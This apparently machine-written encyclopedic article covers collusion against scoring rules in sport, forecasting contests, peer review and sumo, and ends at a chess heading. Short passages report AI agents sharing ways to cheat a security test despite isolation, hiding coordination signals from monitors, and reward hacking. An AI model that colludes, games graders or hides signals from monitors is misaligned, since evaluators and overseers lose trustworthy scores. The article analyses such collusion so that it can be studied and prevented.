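# Collusion among contestants against a competition's scoring rules

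## What collusion among contestants is and what it requires

Contestants collude when they coordinate to get scores or places that their separate efforts would not earn, in a competition whose organiser means to score them separately. Two football teams collude when they settle for a draw because it sends both of them to the next round. So do two students who pass each other answers in an exam. The practice is old in sport and cards, and has since appeared in programming contests, in the peer review of scientific papers and among AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out long tasks by themselves. Much of the theory comes from economists, who have long studied the similar way in which firms act together to keep prices high.

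### The terms

A contestant is any person, team, program or AI agent that receives its own score in a competition or test. The scoring rule turns results, submissions or actions into scores, ranks or prizes. For example, it may award three points for a win, set a pass mark or give a medal to the fastest contestant. Contestants who coordinate form a coalition. Their joint gain is their total payoff when they coordinate minus their total payoff when they play separately.

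Explicit collusion rests on communication or agreement between contestants. In tacit collusion, contestants coordinate only by watching and responding to each other's moves, without communication or agreement. The standard example is pricing algorithms that settle above the competitive price. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) note in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, that "tacit coordination" would be a better legal term, since the firms may never have colluded in the legal sense. In markets, the difference determines whether anyone has broken a rule. Tacit collusion harms buyers much as a cartel would, but de Bijl points out in *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, a blog post for the Dutch competition authority, that it violates no competition rule and leaves no written agreement or secret recording to find.

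The organiser of a contest can write stricter rules than that. Accordingly, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that AI agents collude when, while running, they find a way of coordinating that serves their goals but is prohibited by rules their operators have accepted. They list a steganographic form alongside the explicit and tacit ones, in which agents hide signals in their choice of words or in the size and timing of their bids. This counts as explicit collusion because the agents still send each other messages, although a monitor may find it as hard to spot as the tacit kind.

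### Gaming alone, fixing for gamblers, and teamwork

Collusion starts when a second contestant's cooperation adds something that the first could not get alone. A single entrant can also exploit a scoring rule without colluding. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* (2024) recounts how several women's badminton pairs at the 2012 Olympics lost group matches on purpose to avoid a difficult opponent in the knockout round. A pair with that motive stood to gain from its own defeat and needed no help from another pair. An AI agent that earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking, is also acting alone.

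Match-fixing in the popular sense is also different from collusion against a scoring rule. A Council of Europe treaty, the Macolin Convention, covers any intentional arrangement, act or omission that aims to alter a sporting result improperly for an undue advantage. The Council of Europe's *Typology of Sports Manipulations* (2023) classifies such manipulations partly by who instigates them. In one example, a crime group bribes a tennis player to lose the first set and bets on the outcome. In another, two darts players agree between themselves who will win. The tennis player sells a result to an outsider, and no other contestant need be involved. The darts players coordinate with each other, but they too make their money from bets. Their arrangement would be collusion against the scoring rule if they were seeking a place in the next round, a title or ranking points.

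Whether contestants who help each other are cooperating or colluding depends on whether they are scored as one team. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a security contest in which some teams write software and others look for bugs in it. Entrants may form teams however they wish, but the organisers disqualify software-writing teams that share code with each other.

### Four requirements

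Collusion requires a joint gain, a way to coordinate, a reason not to defect (break the arrangement for immediate personal benefit), and a chance of escaping notice.

The joint gain depends on the scoring rule, so an organiser can sometimes design the rule to remove it. In the security contest just mentioned, teams that report the same bug each get fewer points for it, so two teams that trade their finds reduce the points they get for their own. Contestants can coordinate by talking, or without talking if one course of action is so obvious that both sides expect it. Whether they can expect to get away with it depends on how often the organiser catches colluders and how it punishes them; where no rule forbids the arrangement, the coalition meets this requirement automatically. Defection is easier to explain after an example.

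### A group of four teams

Four football teams, A, B, C and D, are in a group where each team plays the others once. A win earns 3 points and a draw 1, and the top two qualify. A has beaten C and drawn with D, while B has beaten D and drawn with C. Before the last round, A and B have 4 points each, and C and D have 1 each. In the last round, A plays B and C plays D.

| Result of A v B | Final points of A and B | Most that C or D can reach | Who qualifies |
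|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 5 and 5 | 4 | A and B, whatever happens in the other match |
| A wins | 7 and 4 | 4 | A for certain; B may face a tie on 4 points |
| B wins | 4 and 7 | 4 | B for certain; A may face a tie on 4 points |

Suppose that in honest play each of the two matches produces a winner three times in four, and that a team tied on 4 points loses the tie-break half the time. A and B would then lose one of their two places with probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 28%. A draw removes that risk, so their joint gain is about 0.28 expected places. Since the number of places is fixed, C and D together lose the same amount.

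Two teams that would both qualify with a draw can collude without communicating, because each can read the table and knows that the other can too. If only qualifying matters, neither has much reason to defect, since a win adds nothing to a draw and attacking leaves a team more exposed to conceding a goal. The opponent would also see the attack and could retaliate within minutes. A team has more reason to defect if first place in the group brings an easier opponent or a larger prize. Collusion is also hard to detect, because two teams that have agreed on a draw may play much like two cautious teams.

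Real tournaments have produced such opportunities for collusion, most famously when West Germany played Austria at the 1982 World Cup. Organizers responded by starting last-round matches at the same time, but that would not help here, because A and B don't need to know the result of the other match. Simultaneous starts work better against what *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (2022) calls conditional collusion, where an arranged result benefits the colluding teams only if the other match ends in a particular way.

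### Why a partner keeps the bargain

In many arrangements the partner who cheats does better, at least at first. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Here, cooperating means keeping to the collusive bargain, regardless of how that affects the other contestants. With the conventional payoffs, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), so two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each.

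In theory, meeting several times does not help contestants collude if everyone knows which meeting is the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* article explains why, using backward induction. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people in long games of fixed length play much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. Announcing when a contest will end should therefore weaken collusion more near the end than at the start.

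When the end is uncertain, the future can hold a bargain together. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the present one, either because the game may stop or because later rewards matter less. Write D for the payoff from defecting, C for the payoff from colluding and P for the payoff under punishment (the letters no longer stand for teams). Suppose that after any defection both players defect for ever. A player who keeps the bargain then collects C in every round, worth C/(1 − *w*) in total. A defector collects D once and P from then on, worth D + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Keeping the bargain is at least as good when

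*w* ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At 1/2, keeping the bargain and defecting are each worth 6. At 0.8, keeping the bargain is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9.

The threshold rises with the size of the coalition. Ivaldi and colleagues work it out for *n* identical firms that share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and then a price war leaves every firm with none. The formula then gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*n*, which is one half for two firms, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten. The threshold rises because each member of a larger coalition has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting. Ivaldi and colleagues add that punishing must be in the punishers' own interest, or the threat will deter nobody. Harrington (2021), in *Tacit Collusion and Competition Policy*,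 defines collusion as an outcome above the competitive level that a scheme of reward and punishment sustains. Under that definition, the draw between A and B counts as collusion only because each can answer the other's attack during the match.

Collusion becomes possible at the threshold but likely only some way above it. The threshold assumes that each player is sure the other will start by cooperating, so the 0 that a betrayed cooperator receives doesn't affect it. If each player thinks the other is only 50% likely to cooperate, the threshold for the same payoffs rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with 132 students in Potsdam. Pairs played a dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.75. A betrayed cooperator got 70 points in some groups and 0 in others, and some groups could chat freely for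 a minute before the first round. The simple threshold was 0.5 in every version, so it predicted no difference between them. By the last of five games, however, students cooperated more when a betrayed cooperator got 70 points than when they got 0. Students who had chatted also cooperated more, with either payoff and from the first game on, although their messages were not binding. Preventing conversation between contestants is therefore worthwhile for an organiser, even though tacit collusion remains possible.

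Strangers also collude in peer review. Many reviewers at large computer science conferences also submit papers, and some now advertise for partners on public channels. Each partner asks to review the other's paper and promises it a high score. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, show that such a deal should collapse if it happens only once. By the time a reviewer writes the inflated review, it can no longer affect the score of their own paper, so writing it brings only effort and risk, however much a publication is worth. The deal can hold because authors see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines recur every few months, and the recruitment group remembers who kept their word.

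The formula shows how detection affects the threshold. Let *b* be the value of receiving an inflated review and *k* the burden of writing one, which is the extra effort plus the expected penalty. If the two partners are certain to review each other every time, then C is *b* − *k*, D is *b* and P is 0, so the threshold is *k*/*b*. Better detection raises *k*. Once *k* reaches *b*, no weight on the future can sustain the arrangement. This is a simple version of a result that Xing and Brian prove for their fuller model. Language models lower *k* by making a plausible review easier to write. In a simulated conference, Xing and Brian estimated that a two-person deal was worth 3.2 percentage points of acceptance probability. Colluders displaced 70 honest papers, yet the average quality of accepted papers barely changed.

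### Ranked contests and pass-or-fail tests

The cost *k* also depends on whether contestants compete for the same places. Burleigh and Meegan (2017) contrast grading on a curve, where one student can succeed only if others do worse, with absolute grading, which measures each student against a fixed standard. A student who gives away an answer may get a lower grade as a result if the class is graded on a curve, but otherwise loses a little time and takes some risk of being caught.

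Contestants can still collude when they are scored by rank. Two can gain at the expense of a third, as A and B did. If the whole field belongs to the coalition, everyone can ease off together and keep the same rank for less work. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, compared the same kind of work under relative pay, where one worker's effort lowered what the others earned, and under piece rates, where it did not. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates. The paper attributes the gap to workers who took account of the harm their effort did to colleagues. This is evidence that workers held back, which they could do without any agreement.

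Tests of AI systems often resemble the exam with a fixed pass mark. An evaluator may run many agents at once, each on its own task, and no agent loses anything when another passes. Copying a trick to a shared file takes an agent almost no effort, so *k*/*b* is close to zero and agents hardly need the threat of punishment to keep a bargain. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw in the grading. If they cannot communicate, the evaluator should expect one false pass on average. If the first to find the flaw can tell the rest in time, all 100 can pass whenever at least one finds it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Running more agents ordinarily makes the average score more reliable, but when agents can share a flaw it also makes a worthless score more likely.

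Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents shared ways to cheat on a security test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They also report that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

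## How scoring rules reward a coalition

Mathematicians have proved that no scoring rule for a single-prize tournament can both guarantee that an unbeaten contestant wins and prevent every coalition from gaining jointly by colluding. They now study how small a rule can keep that gain. Contests that pay forecasters for accuracy have a similar weakness, although an organiser can at least remove the gains that a coalition is certain to collect.

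### The three-team proof

The usual model is a round robin in which each team plays every other team once and no match ends in a draw. A tournament rule takes the full list of results and gives each team a probability of winning the title, with the probabilities summing to 1. One such rule gives the title to the team with the most wins and breaks ties at random. A knockout is another, though it uses only some of the results.

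A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always gives the title to a Condorcet winner, a team that beats every other team head to head. It is monotone if no team can raise its own chance of winning the title by losing a match it could have won. A rule's manipulability is the most that a coalition of a given size can add to its joint chance of winning by fixing matches among its own members. This measure assumes that the members do not mind which of them wins. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021) gives the example of two esports teams with the same sponsor, which wants either of them to win the prize money.

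Under any Condorcet-consistent rule, which must give the title to a team that beats all the others, there are tournaments in which two teams can raise their combined chance of winning by at least 1/3 by fixing the match between them. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) proves this with three teams. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No team is unbeaten, so the rule may give them any chances *a*, *b* and *c* that sum to 1. If A and B reverse the result of their match, B has beaten both opponents and must win the title. The combined chance of A and B rises from *a* + *b* to 1, a gain of *c*. Similarly, B and C can gain *a*, and A and C can gain *b*. Because the three chances sum to 1, at least one of these gains is 1/3 or more.

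| Pair | Result after the fix | New Condorcet winner | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B beats A | B | *c* |
| B and C | C beats B | C | *a* |
| C and A | A beats C | A | *b* |

The three gains sum to 1, so at least one must be 1/3 or more. If the rule treats the teams alike, each gain is exactly 1/3. Adding more teams does not remove this lower bound. If any number of extra teams all lose to A, B and C, each pair can still create a Condorcet winner, and any chance of winning that the rule gives to the extra teams makes the pairs' gains larger.

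The proof relies only on the Condorcet requirement, and an organiser who gives that up can remove the gain completely. One way is to draw the champion by lot, with one ticket for every match won. A match between two partners gives the pair one ticket whoever wins, so they gain nothing by fixing it. However, a team that won every match in a league of *n* teams would hold only 2/*n* of the tickets, so in a ten-team league it would lose the title four times in five. Schneider and colleagues think no successful sport could accept that.

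### How much common formats allow

A knockout with a random draw reaches the minimum of 1/3. With three teams, one gets a bye and then plays the winner of the other match. In the cycle above, the team with the bye always wins. For example, if C has the bye, A beats B and then loses to C. Each team therefore wins a third of the time, and any pair gains exactly 1/3 by reversing its match. For larger fields, Schneider and colleagues match each draw in which two given teams would profit from a fix with two draws in which they would not, never using a draw twice, so at most a third of all draws are profitable.

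That protection weakens once the teams know the draw, because they can then see whether a fix would help them. If so, it may raise their joint chance from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the bracket as late as possible, though they accept that this inconveniences athletes and fans and may hurt ticket sales.

Colluding teams can gain much more when the title goes to the team with the most wins. Suppose a league has an odd number of teams, *n*, and every team wins exactly half its matches. The teams' chances of the title sum to 1, so however the league breaks ties, some pair has a joint chance of at most 2/*n*. If those two teams reverse the result of their match, one of them finishes alone at the top, and their joint chance rises to 1. The pair therefore gains at least 1 − 2/*n*, which is 0.6 with five teams and about 0.9 with 21.

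These are worst cases that assume the coalition knows every result in advance. Schneider and colleagues show that uncertain results never make a rule more manipulable than this. Upsets tend to make it less manipulable. *Can algorithms make tournament cheating obsolete?* (Schvartzman, 2024) cites work showing that the possible gains shrink if no team has more than a 60% chance of winning any match.

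### Larger coalitions

The three-team cycle extends to coalitions of any size *k*. In a circle of 2*k* − 1 teams, each team beats the next *k* − 1 clockwise and loses to the rest. Any team can become a Condorcet winner if the *k* − 1 teams that beat it agree to lose instead. There are therefore 2*k* − 1 possible coalitions of *k* teams, one for each team that could be promoted. Every team belongs to *k* of them, so a coalition's joint chance of winning without collusion averages *k*/(2*k* − 1). At least one coalition therefore gains at least (*k* − 1)/(2*k* − 1) by colluding. This bound is 1/3 for coalitions of two and 2/5 for coalitions of three, and it approaches 1/2 as coalitions grow.

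Schneider and colleagues conjectured that some rule would attain this bound for every *k*. Searches of small tournaments supported the conjecture by repeatedly finding rules that held the gain to 1/2, but Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019) disproved it in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*. In a tournament of 1,878 teams, no Condorcet-consistent rule can hold every coalition of up to 939 teams to a gain of 1/2. They also constructed a rule that holds coalitions of every size to 2/3, but it is not monotone, so a team acting alone can sometimes gain by losing.

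Coalitions of three are a more realistic worry than coalitions of 939, but the best rule against them is still unknown. *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three* gives a rule that limits the gain to 1/2 for three teams and 1/3 for pairs. When the results come close to producing an unbeaten team, the rule gives most of the chance of winning to the few teams that could profit from a fix, which leaves them less to gain. Nobody has found a rule that lowers the three-team limit from 1/2 to the 2/5 bound, or shown that none exists.

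### Teams that put themselves first

All these results assume that a team will give up its own title for a partner if doing so raises their joint chance of winning at all. This makes sense if the partners can split the prize. In practice, the winner may refuse to pay, the loser's reputation suffers, and both risk a penalty. Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024) therefore add a selfishness level, λ, in *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*. A team will throw a match only if the pair's joint gain is more than λ times the chance of winning that the team gives up. At λ = 0 the team cares only about the pair's total chance, and as λ grows without limit it will give up none of its own chance.

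The three-team cycle also shows how selfish teams must be for a rule to prevent collusion. When A throws its match to B, A gives up *a* and the pair gains *c*, a ratio of *c*/*a*. When B throws to C the ratio is *a*/*b*, and when C throws to A it is *b*/*c*. The three ratios multiply to 1, so at least one of them is 1 or more. So under any Condorcet-consistent rule, some pair will collude if λ is below 1. At λ = 1, a team throws a match only if its partner gains more than twice what the team loses. Pennock and colleagues used a computer search to find rules that stop pairs from colluding at λ = 1 for up to six teams, and they conjectured that such rules exist for any number of teams.

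Older rules fall far short of this, because a weak team often loses very little by throwing a match. In a league of 20, for example, a strong team might beat everyone except one weak team, which loses to everyone else. If the rule picks a champion at random whenever nobody is unbeaten, the weak team gives up a 1/20 chance of winning by throwing its match, while the strong team's chance rises by 19/20. Every rule in the earlier literature required λ to grow with the number of teams.

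In *Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness*, Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang (2025) removed that dependence with a rule that works at λ = 11 for any number of teams. It scores a team partly by how many matches its beaten opponents won, so the weak team's one win over a strong opponent gives it enough chance of winning the tournament that it has reason not to throw that match. In *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?*, Ding, Li and Wang (2026) lowered λ to 2. Their rule gives a bonus to any team that beat an opponent with exactly one defeat. Such a team could make its opponent a Condorcet winner by throwing their match, but it would lose the bonus. It is still not known whether any rule works at λ = 1 for more than six teams.

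Ding and colleagues also settled how far a fix can multiply a pair's chance, which matters more to weak teams than an absolute gain does. The cycle again sets the limit, because a pair that goes from 2/3 to 1 has multiplied its chance by 3/2. A random knockout does badly on this measure, since a fix can raise a pair's chance from zero. A different procedure attains 3/2 by repeatedly picking two surviving teams at random and eliminating the loser of their match until one team is left.

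Schvartzman notes that collusion remains rare in high-stakes sport, although many popular formats are highly manipulable. He suggests that the worst cases may not be typical, or that teams may be too selfish to make the sacrifice. Both explanations are plausible, but neither applies to contests where the partners share an owner, because λ is then close to zero.

### Badminton in 2012 and football in 1982

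Two scandals recur in this literature, and they have different causes. In the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 Olympics, pairs played a round robin in groups of four, and the top two in each group went into a knockout seeded by the group results. A surprise defeat left one of the world's best pairs with a low seed. Some pairs that had already qualified then preferred a lower seed, because it would postpone a meeting with that pair. Four pairs tried to lose, and the organisers disqualified all eight players. The format was not monotone, meaning that a pair could improve its prospects by losing. Two pairs that both want to lose a match are not natural allies, because only one of them can lose it.

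The case that looks like collusion is West Germany against Austria, the last match in their group at the 1982 football World Cup. Two teams would advance from the group, which also included Algeria. Algeria had finished with two wins and one defeat. Austria had won both of its matches, and West Germany had won one and lost one, to Algeria. A West German win would leave all three teams with two wins and one defeat and complete the cycle from the three-team proof, with Algeria beating West Germany, West Germany beating Austria and Austria beating Algeria. The tie-break would then decide which of them went out. West Germany had to win to advance, and Austria would advance even if it lost, as long as it did not lose heavily.

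West Germany scored early, both teams all but stopped competing, and the match ended 1–0. Algeria was eliminated, and West Germany later reached the final. Many spectators were sure that the teams had agreed the result beforehand, but nobody formally investigated. The teams did not need an agreement, since the score after the early goal plainly suited both.

According to Schneider and colleagues, much of the public blamed the players in 2012 for poor sportsmanship, while researchers in voting theory blamed the designers, whose format punished pairs for doing what they could to win a medal. The case against the designers is strong for badminton, because monotone formats exist, such as a plain knockout. Changing only the knockout stage would not have been enough, because, according to Schneider and colleagues, Pauly (2014) showed that the problem in such two-stage formats lies in the group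 stage.

Designers can defend group stages on the grounds that they let a strong team survive a loss. Schvartzman and colleagues point out that Spain lost its first match at the 2010 World Cup and went on to win the tournament, whereas a knockout would have eliminated it immediately. An organiser may reasonably accept some risk of thrown matches in exchange for a better champion.

Designers are less to blame when two teams collude. They could have closed the loophole used in 1982, but the three-team proof shows that no rule that always rewards an unbeaten team can remove every incentive for a pair to collude. Players and those who punish them must therefore bear some of the responsibility. Even the best rule can leave a pair with a gain of a third of a title, so Schneider and colleagues think deterrence might require punishments roughly as large as the value of an Olympic gold medal to a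 career.

### Forecasters who average their beliefs

In a forecasting contest, each contestant reports a probability that some event will happen. Organisers often score these reports with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster acting alone expects to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known one, the quadratic or Brier rule, pays 1 minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes *p* but reports *r* expects to earn (*r* − *p*)² less than by reporting *p*.

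It stops paying once forecasters can share their earnings. Suppose one believes 0.4 and another 0.8, and they agree that both will report 0.6.

| Total squared error | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 |
| Both report 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Joint gain | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The gain is the same either way, so the pair takes no risk. To see why, let the beliefs be *a* and *b*, let *m* be their average and let *d* be half the distance between them, so that the beliefs are *m* + *d* and *m* − *d*. If the outcome is *x*, the honest total is

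(*x* − *m* − *d*)² + (*x* − *m* + *d*)² = 2(*x* − *m*)² + 2*d*².

If both report *m*, the total is only 2(*x* − *m*)². The difference is 2*d*², or (*a* − *b*)²/2, which does not depend on *x*. Forecasters who agree gain nothing, and doubling their disagreement quadruples the gain.

The pair still has to divide the money. If both report the average, each forecaster expects to lose *d*², or 0.04 in the example, and expects the partner to gain 3*d*², or 0.12. If the event happens, the forecaster who believed 0.8 is paid less than an honest report would have earned and needs compensation from the other. A coalition that can make side payments can leave every member better off whether or not the event happens.

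A larger group gains the sum of its members' squared distances from their average. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with beliefs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. When all three forecasters report 0.4, their total pay rises from $1.84 to $1.92 if the event happens and from $2.44 to $2.52 if it does not. This costs the organiser money and hides the forecasters' disagreement. The average forecast is unchanged, but the organiser may trust it too much because the forecasters appear unanimous, and can no longer tell who was most accurate.

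A scoring rule is strictly proper if any false report lowers a lone forecaster's expected pay. Every such rule is open to collusion when each forecaster's pay depends only on their own report and the outcome. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that for any yes-or-no event, forecasters who disagree can always find a common report that pays them more in total than honest reports would, whatever the outcome. That report is not always the average of their beliefs. Under the spherical rule, a standard scoring rule, two forecasters who believe the probability is 0.1 and 0.4 respectively are sure to gain by both reporting 0.275, but not by both reporting 0.25.

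Scoring forecasters against each other does not prevent collusion either. Some contests pay each forecaster their own score minus the average score, so that all payments sum to zero. Chun and Shachter show that any coalition of two or more can still guarantee itself a gain, at the expense of the honest forecasters outside it, unless it includes everyone. Chun and Shachter add that a website could collect forecasters' honest reports, submit a single blended figure for all of them and keep the surplus without their knowledge.

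Under comparative scoring, a forecaster can also benefit from someone else's bad forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and has them forecast badly on questions the forecaster has answered. This improves the forecaster's relative score, much as a team's position improves when a partner throws a match.

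### When an organiser can prevent it

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper scheme could rule out these riskless gains, even one that let each forecaster's pay depend on everyone's reports. Freeman and colleagues came close to finding one. Under their formula, a coalition's reports affect its total pay only through their sum. Raising the sum increases the coalition's pay if the event happens and reduces it if not, and lowering the sum does the opposite, so no change to the reports can increase its pay under both outcomes.

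The formula works only if every report is at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. For five forecasters who must report between 0.1 and 0.9, Freeman and colleagues put the largest payments at around 10¹³ units. The organiser can scale all payments down, but then forecasters earn almost nothing when their reports average about 0.5, whatever each one reports.

A more practical scheme relaxes strict properness. The organiser can pay a fixed sum to everyone who put a probability of more than 0.5 on the outcome that occurred. Two partners cannot profit from averaging their reports, but a forecaster who believes 0.7 has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.9. To encourage truthful reports, the organiser also pays everybody an amount based on the score of the median report. A false report then never raises a lone forecaster's expected payment, and it lowers that payment whenever it moves the median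 away from the forecaster's belief. The combined scheme rules out riskless gains for any set of reports.

*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) presents a class of strictly proper schemes under which no coalition can guarantee itself more money. A coalition willing to gamble may still gain on average. Under Freeman and colleagues' strictly proper formula, for instance, two forecasters with the same belief can raise their expected total by both exaggerating slightly in the direction the whole group leans, though they lose money if the event goes the other way.

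### When only the best forecaster wins

Most forecasting contests rank the entrants and reward the top few rather than paying everyone by score, which gives even a lone forecaster a reason to misreport. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for one prize, where the first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, a 20% chance by their own estimate. By reporting more than 90% instead, the first wins if the event happens, raising that chance to 80%.

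When there is a single prize, a coalition should spread its reports out rather than average them, because averaging brings the partners' scores together and only the best score counts. Suppose two partners believe the probability of an event is 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, and their only rival reports 0.4. If everyone is honest, the partners win if the event happens and the rival wins if it does not. If the partner who believes 0.6 reports 0.3 instead, the pair wins either way. Even without knowing the rival's report, the partners could submit 0 and 1 to guarantee one of them a perfect score.

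Asking about many events makes this much harder. A coalition would need 1,024 entries to cover every possible outcome of ten yes-or-no events. A smaller coalition can still spread its entries over the few events that matter most, and its members have the advantage of knowing some of the other entries. This knowledge helps them choose their own entries, while a contestant without partners has to estimate what others will submit. Witkowski and colleagues describe the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, run by the data-science platform Kaggle. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

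Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must pick its winner at least partly by chance if honesty is to be strictly best for every forecaster. They propose a lottery in which each of *n* entrants starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. This chance rises or falls according to how the entrant's proper score compares with the others' average. A forecaster acting alone then does best by being honest.

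Under the lottery, partners no longer gain by spreading their reports, but they again gain by averaging them, because their joint chance of the prize now rises with their total score. The gain is small. If the partners who believe 0.4 and 0.8 both report 0.6, they add about 1.3 percentage points to their joint chance in a field of three and about 0.7 points in a field of ten. The drawback for the organiser is that the most accurate forecaster may lose the draw. When there are many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues reduce this risk by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries.

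## Arranged results in sumo, chess and esports

Two contestants can profit from trading a result when it matters more to one of them than to the other. This often happens near a threshold, such as the number of wins needed for promotion, when one side is just short of it and the other is safely past it or has no hope of reaching it. The side that gives up the result usually wants cash or a win at a later meeting in return. If the return is due later, the side that owes it may fail to repay it. Members of a bloc, such as a national team, may need no repayment, because they all benefit when one of them succeeds.

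### Sumo wrestlers and the eighth win

Japan's professional sumo wrestlers compete in six tournaments a year, and those at the top level fight 15 bouts in each, one a day. A wrestler who wins at least eight is sure to rise in the rankings, and one who wins seven or fewer drops. Rank determines his salary and whether he does chores for other wrestlers or has servants. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, found that the eighth win was worth about 11 places in the rankings, while any other win was worth about three. They valued each place at roughly $3,000 a year. If a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets one with eight wins and six losses on the final day, the first stands to gain about $33,000 a year by winning and the second gives up about $9,000 a year by losing, so their joint gain from a thrown bout is about $24,000 a year.

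Duggan and Levitt collected almost every top-level sumo bout from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts. If all wrestlers were equally good and each bout were independent, 19.6% of them would finish a tournament with seven wins and another 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% with seven and 26.0% with eight.

They then looked at bouts in which only one wrestler was on the margin, meaning that he could still finish on either side of the threshold. On the last day, this is a wrestler with exactly seven wins. Some of their estimates compare these bouts only with other bouts between the same two men, so a difference in ability cannot explain the results.

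| Day of the tournament | Extra chance of winning for the wrestler on the margin | Share of these bouts rigged, if rigging explains all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 25 percentage points | about 50% |
| 14 | about 15 points | about 28% |
| 13 | about 11 points | about 22% |
| 12 | about 5 points | about 10% |
| 11 | no clear effect | – |

The last column follows from the one before it. Rigging a bout between equals raises the chosen winner's chance from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points, so an average excess of 25 points implies that half the bouts were rigged.

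To test the alternative explanation that wrestlers who need a win try harder, Duggan and Levitt looked at the next time the same two men met. A wrestler who had won on the margin lost to that opponent about 10 percentage points more often than in the bouts around it, and his results were back to normal by the meeting after that. Wrestlers who had lost on the margin showed no such dip. Extra effort can explain why a man wins when he needs to, but not why he does worse against the same opponent next time and then recovers.

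Results between stables, where wrestlers live and train, are also hard to explain by effort. When wrestlers from one stable did unusually well on the margin against another stable, wrestlers from the second tended to do well on the margin against the first. For every 10-point rise in the success rate of wrestlers on the margin in other bouts between two stables, a wrestler on the margin was about 3 points more likely to win. If one stable were simply better at winning bouts that mattered, its opponents should have done worse when they were on the margin.

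The excess wins also vanished in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of rigging. The sample is small and the estimate is imprecise, but publicity should not have made wrestlers less eager for an eighth win. Another test is less persuasive. The advantage disappeared when the opponent was in contention for one of the tournament's cash prizes, which Duggan and Levitt take as a sign that such opponents refused to throw bouts. But an opponent with a prize in reach would also try harder, so the effort explanation predicts the same result.

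Their evidence on reputation is mixed. Veterans did better on the margin than newcomers, as one would expect if it takes time to become known as a reliable partner. But wrestlers who had met more often in the previous year showed no sign of colluding more, although the theory of repeated games predicts they should.

Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean, and Duggan and Levitt used these lists to check both the accusations and their own method. When two men from the corrupt list met, the win rate of the one on the margin rose by 26 percentage points. Bouts that involved anyone from the clean list showed no clear effect. When neither man was on a list, the increase was still 18 points, which suggests that rigging went well beyond the men who had been accused.

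Duggan and Levitt estimated that wrestlers gave back about two thirds of their excess wins at the next meeting. The researchers considered this too little compensation for a thrown bout and suspected that cash made up the rest, but they had no evidence of payments. The Japan Sumo Association dismissed the allegations at the time and had never disciplined a wrestler for rigging.

In 2011, police investigating illegal betting on baseball found text messages on sumo wrestlers' phones that discussed who would win particular bouts and for how much money. Some wrestlers confessed. The Japan Sumo Association cancelled its March tournament and forced out more than 20 wrestlers and stable masters. The scandal confirmed that wrestlers had rigged bouts for money, but not how often this had happened in the 1990s, about a decade before the messages were sent.

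### Agreed draws in chess

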